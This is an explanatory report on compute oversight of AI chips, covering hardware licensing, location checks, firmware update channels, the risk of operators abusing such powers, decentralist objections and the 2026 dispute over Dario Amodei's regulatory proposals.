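# Designing compute oversight to resist capture by its own operators

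## What is compute oversight, and how could its operators capture it?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, or in chip-hours. Compute oversight is any arrangement that lets an outside party see, verify or restrict what people do with AI chips. That party may be a government agency, a treaty body, a chipmaker or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers in its data centres). Whoever runs the arrangement day to day is its operator.

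Some compute oversight already exists. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Proposals go much further, up to chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission. The proposals are mostly meant to restrain reckless developers and hostile states. But the power to monitor or stop AI work can just as easily be used against a business rival, a critic of the government or a foreign country, and the operator is best placed to misuse it.

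### Why oversee AI through its chips?

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but compute requires physical chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the case for compute oversight on four properties. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Access is excludable because sellers can decline to ship chips and cloud providers can decline to rent them. Inspectors can measure how much computation is used. Finally, the supply chain is narrow. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a rule that binds those firms reaches most advanced chips.

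These properties have limits. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. A FLOP count is only a proxy for danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models trained with little compute can have dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs. So compute oversight mostly exposes large organisations, at least while the thresholds stay high.

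### Which tools exist, and which are only proposals?

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by function and rates how ready each one is. One function is monitoring, which means finding out what chips are doing. The readiest example uses data that cloud providers already record for billing and fraud detection, namely which chips a customer rented, for how many hours, and how much power and network traffic the job used. Software trained on such signals has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only with cooperative customers. Nobody has systematically tested it on people who disguise their work.

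Verification means checking that a claim is true. Suppose a developer declares that a model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. A cryptographic proof of training would let an inspector confirm this without relying on the developer's word. Enforcement means constraining or penalising those who break the rules. One example is an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip slows down or stops.

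In December 2026 the available tools are mostly legal rules (export controls and compute thresholds) and ordinary metering (billing records and electricity readings at the data centre). The thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. When Ansari surveyed the EU, the US and the UK in April 2026, none had an independent technical means of checking those figures. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a provider to identify its customers, have a precedent in a 2023 US executive order, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari rates KYC rules as near-term.

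Proofs of training, tamper-resistant on-chip counters and built-in licences remain proposals. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that track FLOP, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop proper on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. The approach depends on the dominance of a few manufacturers, which may fade over about the same period. That puts pressure on governments to deploy early, perhaps before anyone has worked out the protections against misuse. But the hardware has not been built yet, so engineers can still change its design.

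### Keys, signatures and protected hardware

The more ambitious tools rest on a few pieces of cryptography, and so do most of the protections against their abuse.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns any input, from one word to a year of training logs, into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs that give the same string. A developer can therefore give an inspector the hash of a log today, keep the log private, and hand it over a year later. If the log still gives the same hash, nobody has altered it in between.

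A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work out the private key from the public key in any useful time. To sign a message m digitally, the owner combines the message's hash, H(m), with the private key to get a number s, which is the signature. Anyone can then check s against m and the public key. The check succeeds only if s was made with the matching private key and m has not changed since.

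Ansari describes one example, an operating licence designed by the researcher James Petrie. The factory writes the licensing authority's public key into read-only memory on the chip, and small security blocks control essential circuits. A block generates a new random number, the authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against the stored key. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a usage allowance that falls with each computation. The circuit shuts off when the allowance reaches zero. The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

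A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key approved the licence. The signature passes verification even if that person had no lawful reason to approve the licence or had stolen the key.

In attestation, the chip itself uses a private key to sign a statement about its identity, its software or the work it has done. The statement about software is usually a hash, which an outsider can compare with the hash of an approved program. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Together, attestation and a trusted execution environment let a developer put secret data into the protected area while an outside checker confirms which program is handling it. Both depend on the manufacturer, which designed the protected area and vouches for the chip's key. Ansari argues that governance hardware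 need not be unbreakable but should be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can tell when someone has interfered with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar approach to nuclear material.

### Four routes to operator capture

Operator capture happens when those who run an oversight system, or those who gain control of its operators, use it for ends outside its mandate. No authority runs chip licensing yet, so it has no history of abuse to learn from. Analysts have to reason instead from affordances, meaning what a mechanism lets its operator do, regardless of what the operator is supposed to do.

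A government could use compute oversight to hurt its opponents. Know-your-customer (KYC) records of the kind now under discussion would list a customer's beneficial owners, key staff and stated purpose, so a ministry that held them would know which opposition group or newspaper had rented a large cluster. If the ministry also controlled the licences, it could let that customer's licence lapse and cite a paperwork problem as the reason. A state that held the signing key could also switch off chips in other countries, including those an ally had bought years ago. Governments have strong powers over AI developers even without special hardware. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading AI developer, withdraw two models.

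An agency can also widen its own mandate without anyone there intending harm. By Ansari's figures, training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, so a legal threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP covers more developers over time unless someone changes it. The mandate can also widen through stored data, because a tax office or a police force would be interested in customer records that the agency gathered to spot dangerous training runs, and the marginal cost of sharing them is close to nothing.

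People could also misuse the access their jobs give them. A cloud provider's engineer who monitors workloads for the regulator can see how much a customer is spending on its next model, and some cloud providers compete with their customers in AI. A chipmaker's employee with access to the signing keys could sell licences to a buyer the authority had refused.

An intruder needs no position in the oversight system, because a licence signed with a stolen key passes the same check as a genuine one. Designers can make theft harder by concentrating the controls. One proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a single "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. Ansari judges that this is easier to harden physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but that it also creates a single point of failure. Keys involve the same trade-off, since one key that governs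 a million chips is easier to guard than a thousand keys but far more valuable to a thief.

### Two meanings of "capture" in the dispute over the Amodei plan

Regulatory capture is an older idea, in which a regulated industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for instance by obtaining rules that only established firms can afford to follow. In operator capture, companies may well be the victims rather than the culprits. Public argument about AI often confuses the two, as a dispute in late 2026 shows.

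On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to moderate the whole industry's pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the passage most relevant to operator capture. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable, subject to "a well-defined administrative process" that would guard against arbitrary and secretive decisions. The speed limit would start as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait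 substantially at its discretion. Amodei also backs three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" the same day. In the post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. With a doubling every six months, the compute behind leading models grows a hundredfold in a little over three years.

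That is regulatory capture in the proper sense, and the evidence for it is mixed. In October, Sacks attacked an earlier draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. But his post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), allowed that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants stricter AI rules than Anthropic does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the leaked draft was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company hoping for one lenient regulator in place of fifty states would want state law overridden. The November essay is evidence against capture. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks for a federal law that leaves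 states free to go further in most areas and leaves companies liable for harm. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, also observes that licensing does not have to end in regulatory capture.

But Sacks has also used the phrase for something else. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, quotes him saying on a podcast in March that Anthropic's "regulatory capture strategy" aimed at a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Companies would need the government's permission to release a model or sell AI chips anywhere in the world. He suggested that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. Officials would hold the power under such a regime, and Anthropic would need permission like everyone else, so objecting to it is much closer to fearing operator capture.

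The label matters because the problems need different remedies. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would spare the start-ups and largely answer the complaint about fixed costs. But it would leave the power to block training in place, and with only a handful of companies covered, singling one out would, if anything, be easier. Amodei's administrative process offers some protection from arbitrary orders but does nothing about cost.

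It is unclear how much protection this gives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. He still supports the blocking power, despite its "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. His group would prefer to cap the compute that labs may use for AI research. A numerical cap would leave officials less to decide in each case, though someone would still have to set it.

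### The risks and safeguards listed in 2024

Sastry and colleagues had set out the design problem almost three years earlier. Their paper describes tools as strong as remote enforcement through hardware, and they disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. They list three ways oversight could harm the people under it: by threatening personal privacy, leaking sensitive strategic and commercial information, and concentrating power. The other risks they list are that better algorithms, dangerous small models and the incentive to evade oversight could keep it from working.

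They propose five safeguards, which address some of the four routes better than others. Excluding small-scale and non-AI compute keeps most people out of the system, which is probably the best protection on the list for an individual or a small firm but doesn't help a large developer that the government dislikes. Periodically reviewing which technologies to control helps limit the slow widening of a mandate, as does using compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. Privacy-preserving technology reduces what an insider can see. The proposal relevant to a government bent on targeting someone is the broadest one, that all controls should come with substantive and procedural safeguards. None of the five mentions theft of the controls themselves.

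The paper uses "policymaker" for any authority able to change the rules, and adds in brackets that such authorities are "ideally legitimate". Whether they are legitimate affects which safeguards work. A duty to give reasons or a right of appeal restrains an agency only if its government respects the outcome. A government that has decided to use chips against its opponents also appoints the officials who would hear the appeal, so a safeguard against it has to be out of the operator's reach, either in the hardware or under someone else's control.

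## What do decentralists object to, and what would count as an answer?

All five of those safeguards presuppose an overseer, and decentralists doubt that there should be one. They want many independent owners to hold AI compute, with no central control. Decentralists include an internet-governance scholar, free-market campaigners and start-ups that train models over the public internet, and they disagree about much else.

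Decentralists raise four objections to compute oversight. They argue that a control point attracts people who want to abuse it, that officials expand the powers they get for safety, that oversight would entrench the few companies that already own most AI chips, and that people have a right to compute without asking permission. Better design could do a lot to limit abuse and the expansion of powers, but it can do less about concentrated ownership. A person who believes in a right to compute may object even to an overseer that never misbehaves.

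### Does governing AI mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the most sweeping argument. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that "AI" is a loose label for many uses of machine learning, all running on one global system of data, computing power, networks and software. He concludes from three case studies that large-scale machine learning has been part of the internet since its rise and provoked the same policy worries then. He then maps five proposals for governing AI onto the system's four parts, and concludes that real authority over AI capabilities would require control of all four, or "total control of distributed computing".

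Mueller states the political consequence most clearly in an earlier version of the argument, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). Because no state has authority over the whole system, he expects many such proposals to be unworkable or to need "extraordinary centralizations of power that could backfire on their proponents". He would regulate particular applications instead. For example, if a bank used machine learning to turn down borrowers unfairly, regulators could apply lending law without knowing which chips the bank had used.

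The step from some control to total control is doubtful. Supporters of compute oversight like it because it works through only one of Mueller's four parts. A reporting rule for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't affect most people's data, networks or software. Application rules, Mueller's alternative, also have a gap, since they can't address a model that becomes dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it. Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project (IGP), rejects the main version of that danger, in which self-improving software becomes autonomous and all-powerful. Readers who take the danger seriously will think application rules come too late.

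### Abuse and the growth of powers

IGP's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replies to Anthropic, which had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. IGP argues that a pause would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry, and that rival states would not trust one another enough to cooperate. If a pause did work, IGP says, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

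Its precedent for abuse is encryption. In the 1970s the US government classified encryption as a weapon, and for decades it cited national security while trying to keep strong encryption from civilians so that it could continue its surveillance. The comparison is a good one because encryption and computing power both have countless ordinary uses. The attempt eventually failed, and strong encryption is now standard on phones. But anyone can copy encryption software, whereas advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so a government that misused its control over chips would be much harder to escape.

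IGP also worries about a US executive order from the same week. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government confidential access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before wider release. The government uses a classified process to decide which models qualify, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme is growing. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models came later that month, but officials could issue it under existing export controls without expanding the scheme, which is slightly different from what the objection predicts.

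California's SB 1047, a bill that did not become law, would have put safety duties on developers using more than a certain amount of compute. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a US group that favours light technology regulation, accept in *Right to Compute Explained* that the bill's thresholds were meant for only the largest developers. They object that it would have set a "permission slip precedent", after which any lower threshold would be easier to pass.

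This is speculative as a prediction about legislators, but a fixed threshold does cover more models as training runs grow, even if legislators do nothing. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly.

### Who owns the chips now?

Compute is already far from decentralised. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres.) Epoch AI converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s using the chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which only roughly reflects how useful it is in practice. The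 data also miss some owners.

Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Google's compute is split between its own AI lab, other internal work and outside cloud customers. The leading labs probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though their share could grow much larger within a few years. So the 71% is best read as a measure of who could refuse to rent out chips.

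That is the main grievance of people trying to build AI outside these companies. Toth and Oprisa (2026) write in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, "Whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". They were writing on behalf of Spheroid Labs, a start-up that wants to train models on many small machines. Oversight could make matters worse in two ways. Barkley and Chinault argue that limits on what hardware people may own would push them towards the big cloud providers. An oversight agency would also have a reason to prefer five companies to five thousand, because five are easier to supervise.

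The figures do not show that this has happened. The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years, when there was little compute oversight beyond export controls. Concentration evidently doesn't depend on regulation, and it would presumably continue without any oversight.

Ellen Goodman draws the opposite conclusion from the same concentration. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman 2026) criticises the Meta chief executive for promising superintelligence for everyone while saying little about the companies that would own the machines. (Goodman attributes more than 70% of compute to four firms, not counting Meta, but Epoch AI's total includes Meta.) She borrows an argument from the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote in 1984 that free use of a network may require regulation of the infrastructure underneath. She suggests common-carrier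 duties for compute providers, which would require them to serve customers without discrimination. These duties would spread access to compute, but the government would have to enforce them.

### What legal test do "right to compute" laws set?

One US state has written into law the claim that people may compute freely. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict private ownership or lawful use of computational resources, and so infringe the rights to property and free expression, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. US courts apply a very similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden basic rights such as speech.

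The act gives four examples of a compelling interest:

- requiring a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure
- stopping fraud and deception
- protecting people from harmful deepfakes
- dealing with nuisances from data centres

The list doesn't include catastrophic risk from AI, but it is open-ended. A state that wanted to license large training runs could argue that preventing a catastrophe qualifies. It would then have to show that no milder measure, such as a reporting duty, would be enough.

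This puts the burden of proof on the government, which is why it appeals to ALEC (the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators). But the law offers limited protection against operator capture because it binds only state and local government in Montana. A federal agency could still refuse a chip licence there, and so could a chipmaker or cloud provider acting on its own.

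Montana's appears to be the only such law in force. LSSC, which campaigns against state laws that override local ones, counted five further proposals by late April 2026 in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them based on ALEC's model bill (*State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*). New Hampshire's House killed a constitutional amendment, and the state's later bill was sent for further study (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). In Ohio, a committee had approved *House Bill 392* by August, but the full House had not passed it.

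Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* warn that right-to-compute laws could mainly benefit large corporations. The wording of Montana's law supports their concern. It defines computational resources to include any infrastructure that helps to process or store data, so it protects a hyperscaler's data centre as well as a student's laptop. The law therefore offers very little to a decentralist who cares mostly about ownership.

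### What has training outside the big data centres achieved?

If people could train strong models on scattered machines, they would depend less on hyperscalers and have less to fear from an overseer. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call such training distributed when one organisation coordinates it across several distant sites, and decentralised when a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them.

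Both usually rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites combine their changes. Traditionally, they synchronise so often that they need very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer, which often cuts communication by a factor of about 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

Frontier developers already train models across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Decentralised efforts have been much smaller. In 2024, the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research trained models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using chips on different continents. These models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though their makers mainly wanted to show that such training was feasible. No training protocol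 was fully decentralised by mid-2025. Later runs may have gone well beyond 10 billion parameters.

That size is tiny by the standards of compute oversight. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a developer would have to train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 170 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold. The financial gap is even larger. Kryś and colleagues estimate the leading decentralised start-ups' combined venture funding at about $145 million, while Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

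BlockTrain (Toth and Oprisa, June 2026) splits a model into blocks that different machines can train separately, so no worker needs to hold the whole model. In a small text experiment on one machine, its prediction error was 1.36, against about 1.32 for ordinary training. In a run across computers on the public internet, the error fell from 5.58 to 1.81. In simulations, quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of the workers' updates arrived on time. The paper also reports running a 75.8-billion-parameter model across three machines, but running a model is much easier than training one.

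None of this supports the boldest decentralist claim. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, the crypto investor Jake Brukhman (2026) describes a network of independent contributors that is training frontier-scale models and closing the gap faster than either the US or China, and he suggests that the winner may not be a country. Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that helps the decentralised projects and have far more chips to use it on.

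### The cost to detection and shutdown

The same methods make oversight harder. A developer that wanted to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without telling anyone could rent from four cloud providers and do a quarter of the work at each, so that every provider sees a run of half the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Providers might notice it from the volume of data leaving their machines and the addresses it goes to, but they would have to share information with one another. Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer hiding a run could lengthen the interval to make the traffic pattern harder to recognise. Ansari also reports that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

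Mueller's argument looks stronger here. An overseer that began with chips would now be monitoring network traffic and pooling customer records across companies because people were evading the rules. That is well short of total control of computing, but it is a move in the direction he predicted.

Shutdown is the harder problem for decentralists. In a full peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate directly and check each other's work. If one drops out, the others reorganise and keep running. A government could not shut down such a network by pressuring a single company, which is much of its appeal, but nobody could shut it down after an accident either. Kryś and colleagues say that people working on decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem and have no clear solution.

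They take no position on whether decentralised training is good overall, and they don't conclude that governments should suppress it. They list benefits, including less concentrated power and the use of private data without handing it to a central company. They think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society can build adequate defences. Large-scale training still needs many chips, so export controls remain largely effective.

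### Six tests for a design

The decentralist objections suggest six tests for any system of compute oversight.

1. No single party can act alone. Stopping chips or opening customer records takes the agreement of several parties who do not answer to the same superior.
2. No user can be singled out. The operator cannot switch off one newspaper's or one country's chips and leave everyone else's running.
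3. Use is visible. Each time the operator uses a power, it leaves a record that outsiders can check, even if some details stay confidential for a while.
4. Powers cannot grow without consent. Lowering a threshold, adding a purpose or sharing data with another agency needs fresh approval from the people bound by the rules, or from their representatives. So does a software update that gives the operator new abilities.
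5. Small-scale computing stays free. Owners of phones, laptops, home servers and ordinary business or university machines need no permission, and this remains true as hardware improves.
6. Affected parties can contest a decision or leave. They can appeal to someone outside the operator's control, or withdraw from the arrangement on known terms.

Some of these tests conflict with the purpose of oversight. If the operator can't single anyone out, it can't stop one reckless developer without stopping the careful ones too. A right to leave is reasonable for a state that has signed a treaty, but a developer could use it to escape inspection. None of the tests requires redistributing chips, so a system could pass all six while the same five companies still owned 71% of the compute.

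Passing the test would satisfy only some decentralists. Barkley and Chinault accept restrictions that are narrow, justified and exceptional, and might tolerate an emergency power that passed. They would probably still oppose routine licences for training, since they want the law to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a prominent advocate of decentralised technology, has himself proposed a pause built into AI hardware. Toth and Oprisa object to dependence on hyperscalers, so an overseer that exempted small machines might not trouble them much. Goodman, who shares the worry about ownership, would also want access rules.

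Mueller would probably still object. IGP accepts that verification research might help, but it thinks the real obstacle is getting rival states to commit to a common institution, which chip design can't solve. Anyone who wants a network with no off-switch has to reject even a system that passes every test, because several parties acting together could still stop the chips.

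## How narrow can the powers of a hardware mechanism be made?

Several parties acting together can stop a chip only if someone has built a way to stop it, so a designer who fears capture can start by leaving powers out of the mechanism.

The table ranks six mechanisms by what a hostile operator could do with them, starting with the weakest.

| Mechanism | What a hostile operator could do | What the operator still could not do |
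| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation the owner may refuse | Demand signed statements and punish refusal by other means | Affect the chip |
| Location check | Record roughly where each chip is | Slow or stop a chip |
| Region lock without device numbers | Stop every chip in a region | Pick out one owner |
| Networking limit with exemptions | Decide who may build a large cluster | Stop single chips or small groups |
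| Device-specific operating licence | Stop one owner's chips by withholding a signature | See the work or give the chip new functions |
| Remote shutdown with updatable firmware | Stop any connected chip at once, or change what it does | Exceed what the hardware can physically do |

The order of the middle items is debatable. A country that fears a foreign power would probably prefer a networking limit to a region lock, although the region lock burdens any one company less.

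Attestation is the narrowest power because the owner decides whether to pass on the statements the chip signs. If the owner withholds them, the operator can't do anything to the chip. But a government could make the statements a condition of an export licence or a public contract, and the owner might then be unable to afford to refuse.

### What does a 10-millisecond reply reveal?

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a landmark server, which is a server at a publicly known position. The server sends the chip a random number so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number before sending it back, which prevents another machine from answering in its place.

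No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the round-trip time. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. It is probably within 1,000 km, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of full speed and signing takes some time, but the 1,500 km limit holds however fast the cables are.

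If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of that server. This range includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok but not mainland China, so the reply rules out mainland China without showing which of several countries the chip is in. A chip in Taipei would have to answer a local server within about 1 millisecond to rule out mainland China, because the Chinese coast is less than 200 km away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so small network delays matter a lot.

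Reply times can also prove that a chip is near, but not that it is far away. Nobody can remove the delay that distance causes, but anyone can add to it, so a slow reply may mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or only that the network is busy. An official who treated every slow reply as smuggling would accuse many honest owners.

The delay does not show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet passes the check, because the chip is in Malaysia. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that US lawmakers have raised this concern about remote access. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and installs it in a machine near the server.

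One reply to a location check tells a hostile operator very little, but a year of replies from 100,000 chips, matched with sales records, would show who owns large clusters, when they expand and when they stop responding. The operator would still need police, courts or export officials to act on that knowledge, which is why location checks rank so low.

### Locks, limits and licences

A region lock slows or stops a chip if the location check places it outside the permitted area. Engineers could build one in which the operator never learns which chip is being checked. The chip would send a random number to the landmark server, time the reply itself, and keep running if a properly signed answer came back quickly enough. The server would sign every number it received, and the numbers would not identify the chip.

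This makes it hard, though not impossible, for the operator to single out a newspaper's chips, so the design protects individual owners fairly well. Each request still comes from a network address, and the operator could ignore requests from the newspaper's data centre. A relay shared by many customers would hide the address but add some delay. The design hardly protects small countries at all, because even with a relay, the operator could turn off the Singapore server and stop every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals.

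A networking limit is meant to make large training runs impractical by letting each chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed set of partners and slowing every other connection. If the factory sets the limit permanently, an operator has no power to abuse after the sale. But then even developers the government approves of could not build a large cluster from those chips. In practice someone would need a way to lift the limit, and that person would decide who trains large models. Training methods that need less communication between chips also weaken the limit.

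An operating licence applies to one device. Petrie's design relies on thousands of small security blocks. Ansari considers this redundancy its strength, because an attacker has to defeat many of them. The weakness is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them.

These embedded off-switches appeal to people worried about capture because they do so little. The licence check is a fixed circuit, so a hostile authority could let a licence lapse but could not make the blocks report what the chip is working on. But the fixed circuit also means that if a thief gets the authority's private key, no one can replace the matching public key in chips that have already left the factory.

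RAND, a US research institute, has proposed a milder version called offline licensing. The chip can check its licence without connecting to the authority, and it drops to 1% of its performance if the licence runs out. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. At 1% of that speed, they would need about eight years. A hospital running a small model on one chip might get by, slowly, but a company serving thousands of customers would go out of business.

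Ansari describes RAND's idea for building this cheaply by reusing the H100's existing performance counters and adding logic that caps them at a value set in the licence. Ansari rates this approach the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because an owner can reach those counters through the firmware.

An authority that issues offline licences can stop a chip without needing to learn where it is or whether it is switched on, whereas an operator running location checks learns where the chip is but cannot stop it. A system that combined the two would give its operator both powers. A licensing authority would be strongly tempted to combine them, because it would like to know that a chip is still in the right country before renewing its licence.

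A chip with remote shutdown keeps running until a command arrives, whereas a licensed chip stops if the authority does nothing, for instance because a war or a budget dispute has closed its office. An owner can therefore block the shutdown command by unplugging the network cable. On that comparison alone, remote shutdown would rank below licensing. It comes last in the table because of the updatable firmware.

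### Why does an open update channel matter so much?

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. *Part II* of the FlexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections that many devices have, both designed to keep attackers out. With secure boot, a device runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. With rollback protection, the firmware's version number must also be above a value stored in secure memory.

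Suppose that version 1 of a chip's firmware only answers location checks. Whoever holds the signing key releases version 2, which also reports how much computation the chip has done, and then version 3, which halts the chip on command. Each version has a valid signature, so each one installs. Rollback protection prevents the owner from going back to version 1. The key holder has turned a location check into a remote off-switch without modifying the hardware or breaking any cryptography.

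An updatable mechanism is therefore as powerful as the most powerful firmware its hardware could run. A location check with an open update channel belongs in the bottom row of the table, even if officials promise that it will only ever check location. The hardware does set an outer limit, since firmware cannot report data it has no access to. But this limit offers little protection on AI chips, whose firmware already manages their speed and power.

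Every security mechanism has bugs, and if the update channel were closed altogether, each bug would last as long as the chip. Rules also go out of date, as the European threshold shows, and without the channel they could not be revised.

FlexHEG is an attempt to allow updates while restricting who can approve them. It has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors how the AI chip is used and checks that use against a set of rules. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour for strong guarantees, it sits directly in the path of the data entering and leaving the chip, possibly as a modified network card, so that nobody has to trust the chip's own usage reports. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the hardware. It need only show signs of tampering if the system just has to verify past work, but if the system has to guarantee future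 behaviour, the enclosure must permanently disable the AI chip before an intruder can reach the keys or the rules.

Petrie and Aarne's design goals include general-purpose logic, access to workload data and the ability to control the chip's use. Someone who misused such hardware could do almost everything in the table. Other goals on the same list guard against this: open designs that outsiders can audit, no backdoors for surveillance or control, and updates that install only when enough named parties have signed them. But Petrie and Aarne also allow updates that change the rules for accepting later updates, so one bad update with the required signatures could remove the signature requirement.

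A government in a hurry would probably use firmware, which gives the manufacturer, or anyone able to compel it, the widest power to change the mechanism later. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that a version built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Firmware changes are much faster and could perhaps add a licensing requirement to existing chips.

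### A baseline and a ratchet

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses two ways to limit what even a properly approved update can do. One is a baseline ruleset, which the paper describes as a fallback and a bill of rights. The other is a ratchet, a rule about how future rules may change.

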